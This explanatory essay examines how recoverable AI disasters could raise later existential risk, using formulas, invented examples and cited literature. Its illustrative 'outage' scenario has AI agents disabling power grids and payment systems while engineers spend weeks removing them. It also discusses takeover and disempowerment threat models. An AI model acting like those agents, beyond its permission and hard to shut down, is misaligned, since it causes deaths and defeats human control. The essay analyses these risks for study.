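# How recoverable AI catastrophes could raise the risk of existential catastrophe

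## What a recoverable AI catastrophe is

A recoverable AI catastrophe is a disaster that artificial intelligence (AI) causes or makes possible, and that does great harm to a country or the whole world but leaves humanity able to recover. Researchers who study extreme risks usually separate such disasters from existential catastrophes, which permanently destroy humanity's long-term prospects. But a disaster that humanity survives might leave governments weaker, rival states closer to war or a dictator in power, and any of these could make a later existential catastrophe more likely. The indirect risk of the first disaster is the resulting change in the probability of an existential catastrophe. This change could be negative if people learn enough from the first disaster to protect themselves better.

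Indirect risk depends on what happens to the damaged world after people have regained control of a dangerous AI system and shut it off. Whether they could regain control is a separate question.

### Existential catastrophe, including the kinds people survive

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys that potential, which roughly means the good futures still open to us. "Humanity" is shorthand, and Ord explains in a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* that the word does not exclude other animals or the successors of *Homo sapiens*.

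Extinction is the obvious kind of existential catastrophe, but Ord adds two in which people live on. In an unrecoverable collapse, the world loses civilization and never gets it back. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilization survives in a terrible form that nobody can change. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord illustrated the first with survivors in a ruined environment who can never be more than foragers, and the second with "a world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime.

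Civilizational collapse is the loss, across most of the world, of industry, large states and most of the trade that supports them. According to the reference entry *Existential catastrophe*, a collapse is existential only if it is global and irreversible. An existential dystopia is also irreversible. This is usually called lock-in, which means that a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, has become practically impossible to undo.

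Two decades earlier, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had drawn much the same distinction in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. For example, a stolen car is a personal, "endurable" loss, while a fatal crash is personal and "terminal". Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom classed even a conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade as endurable, since humanity could eventually recover from either.

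Bostrom then divided existential catastrophes into four classes. Three depend on the idea of posthumanity, a stage at which technology has given people capacities far beyond those of present humans.

- In a *bang*, intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, whether by accident or by design.
- In a *crunch*, human life goes on but never develops into posthumanity. A collapsed society that cannot climb back to present technology is one example, and a world government that permanently halts progress is another.
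- In a *shriek*, people or their successors do reach posthumanity, but only in a very narrow and mostly undesirable form, such as one that a repressive global regime has chosen.
- In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilization arises and then gradually loses the things worth valuing.

Bostrom thought crunches were much less likely than bangs and advised against letting them dominate people's thinking. But he said they would need a closer look if technological and economic development slowed substantially. A large enough AI disaster could cause such a slowdown.

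By 2013 Bostrom had reworded the definition to cover premature extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable future development. The definition includes the word "premature" because humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only through the heat death of the universe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves treats this definition and Ord's as essentially equivalent.

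### Recoverable does not mean recovered

A catastrophe is "recoverable" if recovery remains possible afterward. Humanity may have a good chance of recovering and still fail to, just as a patient can die of a treatable illness.

Greaves describes two difficulties with defining an existential catastrophe as any event that ultimately causes humanity to lose most of its future. First, nobody could apply the label with certainty at the time, because a dictatorship that looks permanent may fall. Second, the definition could include everyday acts. Helping a stranger across the road could, through a long chain of accidents, change who is born and so lead to a totalitarian takeover a century later. Greaves grants that one could accept calling the good deed a catastrophe, but finds it more natural to say that a harmless event led to a terrible one.

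The alternative is to judge an event by what it does to humanity's prospects. Greaves does this with expected value, the average value of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. An event $C$ is an existential catastrophe if

$$E[V,p] - E[V,p_C] > \alpha\,\bigl(E[V,p] - E[V,p_X]\bigr).$$

Here $V$ is the value of the future, $p$ is the set of probabilities the evidence supports beforehand, $p_C$ is what those probabilities become if we suppose that $C$ happens, and $X$ is immediate, painless extinction. The left side is the expected loss from $C$. The bracket on the right is the loss from extinction, and $\alpha$ is the share of that loss that counts as large. Greaves suggests 90% for $\alpha$ and thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

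An AI disaster can seriously harm humanity's prospects and still be recoverable by a wide margin, as an invented example shows. Suppose the future is worth 1 if no existential catastrophe ever happens and 0 if one does, and the chance of one is 10%. The expected value is then 0.9. A disaster that raises the chance to 15% lowers the expected value to 0.85, a loss of about 6%. Even with $\alpha$ at 50%, the disaster would have to push the chance above 55% to be an existential catastrophe itself.

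A recoverable catastrophe has to leave a substantial chance of recovery, not just a bare possibility. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, with about a 1% chance that someone overthrows it. Greaves still counts the takeover as an existential catastrophe, because it shifts nearly all of the probability to bad futures.

An existential catastrophe occurs when the loss becomes permanent, which may be long after an earlier disaster that contributed to it. If a pandemic kills a tenth of humanity, and thirty years later the survivors destroy themselves in a war that the pandemic helped to cause, the war is the existential catastrophe. The pandemic was a recoverable catastrophe that raised the risk of one. People living through such a period may not know when recovery has become impossible. In another of Greaves's cases, a resistance movement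 keeps hoping to overthrow a regime that advanced AI has secretly made permanent.

A society recovers materially when it regains advanced technology and large-scale organization. After an unrecoverable collapse, people survive for a time but never regain these. Full recovery means that humanity's prospects are about as good as they were before the disaster. A society could recover materially but not fully if, for example, it rebuilt its factories and power stations under rulers whom nobody could remove. Full recovery is also much harder to observe than material recovery.

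### Three illustrative disasters

Three hypothetical cases help to keep the discussion concrete. All three are inventions, and the numbers in them only fix the scale.

In one pandemic scenario, a small group uses AI assistance to create and release a dangerous pathogen. Over two years, the disease kills tens to hundreds of millions of people. Governments shut down the AI service the group used, and the outbreak eventually ends.

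**The outage.** AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, disable electricity grids and payment systems in several large economies. Engineers need weeks to isolate and delete the agents. Thousands of people die, mostly from hospital failures, cold and shortages, and the economic damage is enormous.

In one hypothetical case, a military AI system mistakes civilian activity for an attack and launches a strike that kills several thousand people in a neighboring country. The state that owns the system switches it off and says the strike was an error, but the neighboring country has no strong reason to believe this.

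The pandemic is by far the deadliest, but it might not do the most damage to humanity's long-term prospects, because the border strike begins with one state killing another's citizens.

### How the indirect argument began

Writers had asked before 2015 how survivable disasters would affect the distant future. Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?*, first written before July 2015, considered both good and bad later consequences. Nick Beckstead's *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (2015), published that August, made the fullest early case that the bad consequences deserve serious weight. The post explained the thinking of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker later renamed Coefficient Giving.

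Beckstead was answering a view then common among people who cared most about the very long term. On that view, humanity would eventually recover from anything short of extinction and end up roughly where it was already headed, so preventing extinction mattered overwhelmingly more than preventing lesser disasters. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued, for example, that enough people would survive most disasters to preserve the species, in bunkers if necessary, but that a superintelligent machine could seek out the survivors.

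The reply compares the probability of outright extinction with the probability that an event kills hundreds of millions of people and civilization never fully recovers. For nearly every hazard Beckstead knew of, mass death was much more likely than extinction, so even a small chance of failed recovery could make the two probabilities equal. If mass death were twenty times as likely as extinction, for instance, a one-in-twenty chance of never fully recovering would make them equal. Beckstead gave no such figures, but guessed that full recovery is significantly more likely than not and that the two probabilities are still "in the same rough ballpark". Beckstead concluded that funders should work on both kinds of event, and called this a "dual focus".

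The general reason to doubt that civilization would recover is that nobody understands very well what has driven the scientific and social progress of the last few centuries. Historians whom Beckstead consulted disagreed about whether that progress was bound to happen. David Christian thought that some very broad features of industrialization, such as the use of fossil fuels, were essentially inevitable once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge down the generations. Joel Mokyr held that the Industrial Revolution needed an unusual scientific culture that had grown up in Europe, and that without it other countries would never have developed computers or antibiotics. If Christian is right, a disaster would mostly delay progress, but if Mokyr is right, it could permanently destroy the scientific culture that progress depends on.

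Past catastrophes provide little evidence for deciding between them. By the post's estimates, the First World War, the 1918 influenza and the Second World War each killed about 5% of the world's population or less. The Black Death killed between 17% and 45%, but it struck before rapid progress had begun. Beckstead compared humanity to someone who is looking after a sapling without knowing how saplings work, and who would be rash to assume that it will reach full height after losing 40% of its branches.

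This reasoning is a good argument against putting the chance of failed recovery at zero. It is much weaker support for the "ballpark" claim, which needs a rough estimate of that chance and rests only on Beckstead's judgment for one. The difficulty shows in an exchange under the post, where a commenter, Colin Rust, observed that historians usually credit the Black Death with raising wages and loosening serfdom in Western Europe. Beckstead answered that the world may now be in a different regime, so we can learn little from the episode about a similar shock today. That is fair, but it means the largest disaster on the list supports neither side. Rust's other example is more relevant to AI. The First World War killed far fewer than hundreds of millions of people, yet it arguably caused or worsened both the influenza pandemic and the Second World War. A list that treats each hazard separately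 will miss the way one crisis can make others more likely.

Beckstead also described specific ways a survivable disaster could lead to a permanent loss. If it struck hardest where innovative science is concentrated, research might stall for decades, leaving humanity exposed to another catastrophe in the meantime. Authoritarian states might gain on open societies, intolerant values might take root, and violence between states might return. Beckstead wrote that the risk of building a superintelligent system with the wrong values would be much higher if less careful scientists built it for an authoritarian regime in a violent world. Beckstead also considered the chance that a disaster would serve as a warning, or would delay dangerous technology until society was wiser. Beckstead concluded that these benefits do not outweigh the harms, but admitted that this would be hard to justify formally.

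Two features of the argument limit how far it applies to AI. First, Beckstead made AI the one possible exception to the comparison of totals, because extinction caused by AI might be about as likely as a lesser AI catastrophe. That exception affects which disasters to work on first, but it doesn't settle how much a given disaster would raise later risk. The second and more serious limit is the threshold of hundreds of millions of deaths, which only the pandemic could reach. The outage and the border strike would kill far fewer people than shocks the world has already absorbed, so the sapling argument gives little reason to worry about them, and any case for concern has to rest on the particular routes.

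### How severe a disaster each mechanism needs

Some of those routes depend very little on how many people die. Political mechanisms can start from fear, blame or a disputed explanation of the catastrophe, while physical ones require destruction on a vast scale. Easily mined coal, for example, matters to recovery only if people have lost modern industry and must rebuild it. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* makes a related point about outcomes, which is that a totalitarian regime could come to power with little or no bloodshed, while an unrecoverable collapse would probably involve a great many deaths.

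Beckstead did not rank the mechanisms by severity. When discussing violence between states, he had in mind a "sufficiently extreme" catastrophe. A less extreme AI disaster could be enough, because a military system can itself cause a confrontation. The ranking below is an inference from how each mechanism works, and the middle rows could reasonably be ordered differently.

| Mechanism | Least severe disaster that might start it | How it could raise later existential risk | Closest scenario |
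|---|---|---|---|
| Arms racing and war between great powers | Modest: perhaps thousands of deaths, if one state blames another | States build more dangerous weapons and cooperate less on shared threats | Border strike |
| Emergency powers that become permanent | Modest to serious: widespread fear or disruption, even with few deaths | Rulers use advanced technology to make their hold on power irreversible | Outage |
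| A hurried second attempt at advanced AI | Serious: enough to interrupt development while chips and knowledge survive | Developers restart under pressure and with less care | Outage or border strike |
| Weakened institutions | Serious to severe: heavy losses of money, staff or public trust over several years | Governments handle the next shock badly | Outage or pandemic |
| Worse values | Severe: long hardship, or damage concentrated in open societies | Intolerant values spread and then become locked in | Pandemic |
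| A long stall in science | Very severe: mass death or the loss of leading research centers | Humanity stays exposed to other dangers for longer | Pandemic at its worst |
| Depleted resources | Civilizational collapse | Survivors lack the accessible fuel and ores to industrialize again | None, unless further disasters follow |

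## How to calculate the indirect risk

Let $C$ be a recoverable AI catastrophe and $X$ a later existential catastrophe of any kind. (In Greaves's formula, $X$ meant only immediate extinction.) The indirect risk of $C$ is how much the total probability of $X$ would fall if someone could guarantee that $C$ would never happen.

In futures where $C$ was not going to happen anyway, the guarantee makes no difference. In all other futures, which have a combined probability of $P(C)$, it changes the probability of $X$ from what it would be after the disaster to what it would be without one. Averaging over all the futures gives

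$$\text{indirect risk} = P(C)\times\bigl[P(X \text{ if } C) - P(X \text{ if not } C)\bigr].$$

$P(C)$ is the chance that the disaster happens within a chosen period. $P(X \text{ if } C)$ is the chance of a later existential catastrophe if it does. $P(X \text{ if not } C)$ is the chance in those same futures if something had stopped the disaster and left everything else unchanged. Both chances of $X$ need the same deadline, and it should be distant. If a disaster interrupts AI development for thirty years and the calculation ends after twenty, risk that was only delayed will look as if it was removed.

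Suppose the disaster $C$ has a 10% chance of happening and would raise the later risk from 10% to 15%. The indirect risk is $0.10 \times (0.15 - 0.10) = 0.005$, or 0.5 percentage points. Total risk is 10.5% in the actual world and 10% in a world that is safe from $C$. The disaster would raise the later risk by half if it happened, but beforehand it adds much less to the total because it probably won't happen.

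If people instead treat the disaster as a warning and the later risk falls to 7%, the indirect risk is $0.10 \times (0.07 - 0.10)$, or −0.3 percentage points. If 15% and 7% seem equally likely, the average is 11%, which gives +0.1 points. A total near zero may therefore be the sum of two large effects that nearly cancel.

The same method works for a single route. Suppose there is a 5% chance that $C$ leads to civilizational collapse, and a 10% chance that a collapsed civilization never recovers. If a collapse of this kind would hardly ever happen without $C$, the branch contributes $0.10 \times 0.05 \times 0.10$, or 0.05 points. This is a tenth of the 0.5 points in the main example and is already part of them, so the other nine-tenths would have to come from routes such as war or dictatorship. (All of these inputs are invented. Published estimates of collapse and recovery come later.)

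### A disaster is also a symptom

A country whose AI agents knock out its own power grid was probably badly run in other ways. So if we could survey many possible worlds, existential catastrophes would be more common in those that had suffered an AI disaster, even if the disaster had done no lasting harm. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay about using betting markets to choose policies, makes the general point that even if $A$ follows in 90% of the cases where you observe $B$, you still don't know how likely $A$ is if you bring $B$ about yourself.

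To see how large the error can be, suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run, and nobody knows which.

| | Well-run world | Badly run world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the AI disaster | 2% | 18% |
| Later existential risk without the disaster | 4% | 16% |
| Later existential risk with the disaster | 9% | 21% |

The disaster raises the later risk of existential catastrophe by exactly 5 percentage points in both well-run and badly run worlds. But nine out of ten disasters happen in badly run worlds, so the later risk is 19.8% among worlds with a disaster and about 9.5% among worlds without one. Subtracting one from the other gives an effect of 10.3 points, roughly double the true figure. The excess comes from bad government, which preventing the disaster would not have changed.

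The usual correction is to compare like with like and then average. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* does this for the question of whether electing Clinton would make a nuclear attack more likely, when the overthrow of Kim Jong-Un could affect both the election and the attack. For an AI disaster, the corresponding formula is

$$P(X \text{ if } C) = \sum_w P(w)\,P(X \mid C, w),$$

where $w$ is a kind of world and the vertical bar means "among the cases where". This gives 15% with the disaster and 10% without it, the figures in the main example. The weights $P(w)$ are harmless here only because the disaster does equal damage in both worlds. If it did more damage in the badly run one, that world should get nine-tenths of the weight, since nine-tenths of the disasters happen there.

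In practice, the correction serves to discipline one's judgment, because nobody has the data to calculate it. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* also points out that the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of causes to hold fixed. Ten yes-or-no causes would mean comparing 1,024 kinds of world.

Greaves faces the same problem when defining existential catastrophe. If the public found proof that AI had secretly made the regime permanent, the discovery would make the future look far worse without making it worse. A definition based on conditioning, which keeps only the futures that contain the discovery, would class the discovery itself as an existential catastrophe. Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, which moves the probability of each future without the discovery to the futures that would have followed if the discovery had happened, leaving the earlier history unchanged.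 The word "if" in the indirect-risk formula refers to imaging rather than conditioning.

After a disaster, someone who knows nothing else about the world should put the later risk at 19.8%, because the disaster is evidence that the world is badly run. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing the disaster should use the 5-percentage-point figure instead.

### What would have happened instead

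"Not $C$" covers different futures. Developers might build advanced AI safely, or they might keep taking risks and happen to avoid this disaster. Suppose safe success has a 60% chance and leaves a later risk of 4%, while continued risky development has a 40% chance and leaves a later risk of 19%. The average is the 10% in the main example. If the disaster leads to a later risk of 15%, that is 11 percentage points higher than after safe success and 4 points lower than after continued risky development. Two people could therefore agree on all these numbers and still disagree about whether the disaster raised the later risk, because they are comparing it with different alternatives.

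The relevant alternative depends on how the disaster would have been prevented. In the outage scenario, a last-minute software patch might stop the agents but leave their developers as careless as before. Stricter testing across the industry would bring the world closer to safe success, but much of the benefit would come from the testing rather than from avoiding the outage.

For a narrow fix like the patch, 40% is probably too low, because the relevant futures are those where a disaster was about to happen, and in most of those the developers were presumably already taking risks. If risky development made up 80% of the alternative, the later risk without the disaster would be 16%, and the indirect risk would be −0.1 points. So whether the indirect risk is positive or negative can depend on a judgment about this share, which is left unstated in many discussions of AI disasters.

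### Ord's definition of a risk factor

Ord's term for something that makes existential catastrophe more likely without necessarily being one is an existential risk factor. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) restates the definition to include situations and events that reduce our ability to respond to a catastrophe. In a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord explained how to measure one. Imagine pressing a button that removes the factor, and ask how much total existential risk over the next century would fall. For a factor $F$, in symbols,

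$$\text{contribution of } F = P(X) - P(X \text{ if } F \text{ were absent}).$$

If $F$ is the AI disaster, this is the same quantity as the indirect risk. In the main example it is 10.5% minus 10%.

Ord's example is war between great powers. Ord guessed that removing it would eliminate about a tenth of all existential risk over the century. Since Ord put the total at one in six, war's share would be about one in sixty, much more than the risk from asteroids. Part of the gain would come from countries cooperating more and building fewer weapons, which requires removing the threat of war as well as war itself. Similarly, fear of an AI attack could start an arms race even if no attack ever came, and a formula that begins with the probability of the attack will leave out that harm.

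In the same interview, Ord was doubtful about "double catastrophes". If two independent events each have a one-in-a-hundred chance, the chance of both is only one in 10,000. Ord supposed, for example, a one-in-twenty chance of extreme warming that multiplies the risk from natural pandemics by ten. But Ord puts the existential risk from natural pandemics at only about one in 10,000 per century, so the combination adds less than 0.005 percentage points. An indirect effect is large only if the first event increases a risk that is already large. Ord suggested that even moderate climate change might matter if the strain on governments raised the risk from AI or engineered pandemics by a tenth. A recoverable AI disaster could matter in the same way, because it may be followed by a second attempt at advanced AI, which is itself one of the biggest risks.

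### Three layers of defense

The risk-factor definition measures how much harm a disaster does but doesn't explain how. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), offer a model that helps with this. They describe three layers of defense that a danger must get through before it can cause extinction. *Prevention* stops a catastrophe from starting, *response* keeps it from becoming global, and *resilience* lets enough people survive and rebuild. For any one danger, the probability of extinction is

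$$p = c \times g \times e.$$

Here $c$ is the chance that the danger gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, $g$ is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and $e$ is the chance that the global catastrophe causes extinction. Each probability is conditional on the earlier layers having failed, so we can multiply them even when the failures are related.

The model is useful here because proportional changes to the three probabilities multiply, so halving or doubling any one of them does the same to $p$. The next example, again with invented numbers, shows how the outage might affect the danger from a later engineered pandemic.

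| Layer | What its failure means | Before the outage | After the outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention ($c$) | Someone releases a dangerous engineered pathogen and an epidemic begins | 20% | 25% |
| Response ($g$) | Health agencies fail to contain it | 10% | 20% |
| Resilience ($e$) | Humanity dies out, at once or after failing to rebuild | 5% | 6% |
| Extinction ($p$) | All three layers fail | 0.1% | 0.3% |

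Only one of the three layers has become much weaker, yet the probability of extinction has tripled. By Ord's measure, an outage with a 10% chance of happening contributes 10% of the 0.2-point increase, or 0.02 points. A full estimate would repeat this calculation for every other danger the outage could affect.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect global catastrophes to weaken these layers, and they warn that two in quick succession might cause extinction when neither would have alone. As a smaller precedent, they cite the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack at one airport diverted planes to another, which became so crowded that aircraft couldn't use separate routes for taxiing and takeoff. Without that safeguard, which would normally have prevented the accident, two planes collided on the runway.

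The model has two weaknesses when applied to AI disasters. It leaves out interactions between layers and between different dangers, although a measure that helps with one danger can hinder work on another. In the paper's example, traffic restrictions during a pandemic could slow research on a treatment but also hinder terrorists. Such side effects would be widespread after a large outage, so changing three numbers separately is at best a rough guide. The model also covers only extinction, so the table above doesn't account for the risk of a permanent dictatorship.

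### Counting the same risk twice

Adding the indirect risk to an existing estimate of the total existential risk from AI will often count it twice. In the main example, a forecaster who puts the total at 10.5% has already included the 0.5 points of indirect risk, and adding them again would give 11%. The points would need to be added if the forecaster had instead said 10%, assuming that no disaster happens.

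It is often hard to tell whether a forecast already includes the indirect risk. Many people in the field give a "p(doom)", their personal probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" generally covers extinction, permanent disempowerment or civilizational collapse, and that there is no standard method for estimating it. Forecasters who counted AI-caused collapse as doom have already included one of the indirect routes. If they didn't require the collapse to be permanent, they may also have included some recoverable catastrophes.

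*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a powerful system, with accumulative ones, in which smaller AI harms build up until society can no longer withstand a shock. Accumulative risk consists largely of indirect routes to existential catastrophe, so adding a separate estimate of indirect risk to it would count many of the same futures twice.

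One remedy is to divide the ways of reaching $X$ into branches that don't overlap, so that each is counted only once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) does this by giving gradual disempowerment its own branch, separate from any branch that begins with a civilization-scale AI catastrophe. It also warns that multiplying the separate probabilities of irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment and extinction generally won't give the total, since these may not be independent.

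Risk estimates for different hazards can also overlap. If an AI outage leads to a nuclear war that kills everyone, an AI forecaster and a nuclear forecaster may both count the same deaths. Ord makes this point about risk factors, whose contributions don't have to add up to the total risk. Suppose that 0.5 points of existential risk come from futures that need both an AI disaster and a war. Preventing either one would remove all 0.5 points, so each contributes 0.5 by Ord's measure, and adding them gives 1 point, twice the actual risk.

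### Whether the estimates are too speculative to use

Critics can fairly object that nobody can measure either of the probabilities in the brackets. No civilization has been through a large AI disaster. If each probability could be anything from 5% to 20%, the difference between them could be anything from −15 to +15 percentage points, and we would not know whether preventing the disaster made the distant future safer. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours, suspected that people are drawn to stories in which several things go wrong, because each added detail makes a story more vivid, though also less likely. Ord also worried that people could use the idea of a risk factor to relabel whatever they already wanted to work on, such as better schools, as work on existential risk.

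In a later essay, *Existential Risk*, Bostrom answers a similar complaint about existential risk in general. He argues that most of the danger this century may lie in speculative scenarios with no rigorous probabilities, but that a risk that is hard to quantify may still be large. This is correct, and it rules out treating the indirect risk as zero just because nobody can measure it, but it doesn't help us decide whether the indirect risk is positive or negative.

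A better reply is that much of the uncertainty affects both probabilities equally. Someone may be unsure whether the later risk is 5% or 20% because they don't know how hard it is to control advanced AI. That difficulty is much the same with or without an earlier disaster, so the two probabilities are likely to be both high or both low. The same person might be fairly confident that the disaster would raise the later risk by between a tenth and a half. With a 10% chance of the disaster, the indirect risk would then be between 0.05 and 1 percentage points. That is a twentyfold range, but it is much narrower than the objection implies, and all of it is above zero.

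The formula also limits how high or low the indirect risk can be. If the disaster has a 10% chance of happening and the later risk without it is 10%, the indirect risk must be between −1 and +9 percentage points, whatever the aftermath. Someone who thinks AI has a 20% chance of directly causing extinction can therefore be sure that this particular disaster's indirect risk is smaller.

The reply does not justify confidence about whether the effect would raise or lower existential risk. Such confidence is hard to justify for an AI disaster as a whole, because the disaster could serve as a warning that reduces later risk, and because the effect depends so much on what would have happened otherwise. It is easier to justify for some individual routes. Losing the staff who watch for new epidemics would almost certainly make the next one more dangerous, but a ten-year halt in AI development could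 make the world safer or more dangerous, depending on what people did with the time.

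## Weakened institutions and exposure to the next shock

Perhaps the simplest way for a recoverable AI catastrophe to raise later existential risk is to weaken the institutions that protect against other dangers. One of those dangers may then arrive before people have repaired the damage.

In the pandemic scenario, the disease kills many of the doctors, nurses and laboratory staff who treat and study it. Governments borrow heavily to support people who cannot work, and later cut other services to pay the interest. Hospitals and power stations go without maintenance. People who think the authorities failed them become less willing to obey another stay-at-home order. If someone released another engineered pathogen eight years later, health agencies would have fewer specialists and older equipment, and fewer people would follow their advice.

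Each loss also slows the repair of the others. A government needs money and trained engineers to rebuild a power grid, and it needs some public trust to raise the money. Money may still be the easiest thing to restore, because some of the most important institutions have tiny budgets. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen repeat Ord's example of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons. Its annual budget was only $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. A finance ministry could cut funding this small almost without noticing, but it could also restore the money in a single budget, whereas replacing an experienced virologist takes a decade or more.

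Something like this happened in 1918, when influenza reached Europe and the United States while civilian hospitals were severely short of staff, partly because doctors and nurses were away at the war (Aassve, Alfani and colleagues, *Epidemics and Trust*). In rural Kentucky, the Red Cross reported that sick people were starving because their healthy neighbors were too frightened to go near them. The influenza killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people worldwide, but the world recovered from both it and the war. A second shock during the repair period is therefore not enough for an existential catastrophe. The second shock must also be one that weakened institutions fail to stop and stronger ones would have stopped.

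### The repair gap

The time between a disaster and the end of repairs is a gap in society's defenses, and a simple model gives the chance that another shock falls within it. Suppose serious shocks arrive at random at an average rate of $h$ per year, and repairs take $R$ years. The chance of getting through all $R$ years without a shock is $e^{-hR}$, so

$$P(\text{a shock during repairs}) = 1 - e^{-hR}.$$

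If a serious shock comes once every fifty years on average ($h$ = 2%) and repairs take 15 years, the chance is about 26%.

| Yearly rate of shocks | Repairs take 5 years | Repairs take 15 years | Repairs take 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 26% |
| 2% | 10% | 26% | 45% |
| 4% | 18% | 45% | 70% |

Repairing twice as fast helps exactly as much as halving the rate of shocks, because only the product of $h$ and $R$ matters. A government usually has more control over its own repairs than over how often shocks occur.

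The 26% is not the amount by which the AI disaster raises existential risk. Another shock might well have arrived in those 15 years anyway, and the disaster matters only if it makes that shock more dangerous. Suppose a serious shock has a 1% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe when institutions are intact and a 3% chance when they are weak. The disaster then adds about 0.26 × 2, or 0.5 percentage points. If the disaster itself has a 10% chance of happening, this route contributes 0.05 points of indirect risk. (The inputs are again invented.)

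The model leaves out several things that could change the answer a lot. Repairs are gradual, and if the weakness shrinks steadily over the 15 years instead of ending all at once, the added risk falls by about half. The rate $h$ may also change. A disaster could cause the next shock, most obviously by starting a war, and doubling $h$ would raise the 26% to 45%. But if governments responded by halting AI development, dangers from AI might become rarer for a while. The model also gives all institutions the same repair time, although payment systems might recover in weeks and public trust in decades. Finally, it assumes that repair returns society to where it started, but some institutions never recover and others end up better than before.

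### Harm that builds up without a single disaster

AI might also wear institutions down through many smaller harms. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University calls this accumulative risk and contrasts it with decisive risk, such as a sudden machine takeover. On the accumulative hypothesis, even a modest trigger could cause permanent collapse once society is fragile enough.

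Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the world economy has split into rival blocs, and criminals can take over household devices and use them to attack power grids. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people trust each other too little to restore order. Governments are too busy with crises at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

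The trigger in this story is similar to the one in the outage scenario, and the main difference is the condition of society beforehand. So whether society can recover from an AI disaster may depend more on how much earlier damage people had left unrepaired than on the disaster itself.

The last step, from a worldwide crisis to a permanent collapse, is the hardest to defend. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to rebuild, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a crisis could spread, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. COVID-19 is also an imperfect example, since economies reopened and the same connections that spread the virus were used to distribute vaccines.

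The hypothesis also relies on critical thresholds, beyond which a small push causes collapse, but Kasirzadeh leaves locating them to future research. Until they are located, it is hard to tell a society close to collapse from one that keeps absorbing damage and recovering. Kasirzadeh concludes there is "no inherent reason" to find the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That may be right, but it gives no estimate of how likely either is.

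Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make the more modest claim that AI systems already in use can act as existential risk factors, even without a disaster or human-level AI. For example, the systems that choose what people see on social media may make voters more polarized. Elected representatives then become less willing to compromise, which makes it harder to pass laws on any serious problem, including existential risks. False information also weakens the response to pandemics, because quarantines and vaccination campaigns work only if most people cooperate. And when convincing fakes are common, people can dismiss genuine evidence as fake, which researchers call the "liar's dividend". This could be a serious problem after an AI disaster, when a government has to convince its own citizens, and perhaps a hostile neighbor, of what happened.

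These pathways are plausible, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say they are not trying to assess AI's net effect. By Ord's measure, a risk factor must raise total risk on balance. An AI system that spreads rumors about vaccines is a risk factor only if the harm outweighs the benefit of other AI systems that help design better vaccines. The argument would need an estimate of how strong each link is, as well as a reason to think the link exists.

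Social media's effect on politics also has only a limited bearing on indirect risk. If social media is already making countries harder to govern, it will probably go on doing so whether or not an AI disaster happens. The resulting danger is present in both of the probabilities that the indirect-risk formula compares, so most of it cancels out. The part that doesn't cancel out is an interaction effect, in which the same disaster may do more harm to a country whose politics were already in trouble.

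### What past crises did to politics and trust

The best long-run evidence on politics comes from banking crises. In *Going to Extremes*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015) collected the results of 827 parliamentary elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014 and the dates of 103 systemic banking crises. They compared recessions that came with a banking crisis to ordinary recessions and to unusually deep recessions without one.

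In the five years after a banking crisis, far-right parties' share of the vote rose by about 30% on average in relative terms. In the raw averages, it rose from about 6% to about 10%. Street protests rose from about 1.2 to nearly 3 a year. After crises since the Second World War, governing parties also lost 4.4 percentage points of the vote, and on average about one extra party entered parliament. Before the war, crises had no clear effect on either.

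Parliaments also became more fragmented after the postwar crises. Funke and colleagues found that the chance of two randomly chosen members of parliament belonging to different parties, their measure of fragmentation, rose by about 6 percentage points. In the years after a crisis, greater fragmentation tended to coincide with more government crises, in which a government was in danger of falling. But this is a correlation, and a fragile coalition doesn't necessarily mean a weak state, since health inspectors can keep working while ministers are replaced.

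Most of these effects disappeared within ten years. If the next shock would be more dangerous because of political disruption, the repair gap lasts at most about ten years. At a 2% yearly rate of shocks, the chance of another one within ten years is about 18%.

After deep recessions without a banking crisis, by contrast, people rallied behind the government. Its vote share was about 9% higher in the third year, although the gain had vanished by the fifth. Funke and colleagues suggest that voters forgive a crisis that seems to come from outside, such as an oil shock or a war, but not one that they blame on bad policy and favoritism. They did not test this explanation, and their estimates for the deep recessions are imprecise. By the fifth year, the difference in far-right voting between the two kinds of recession is no longer statistically clear.

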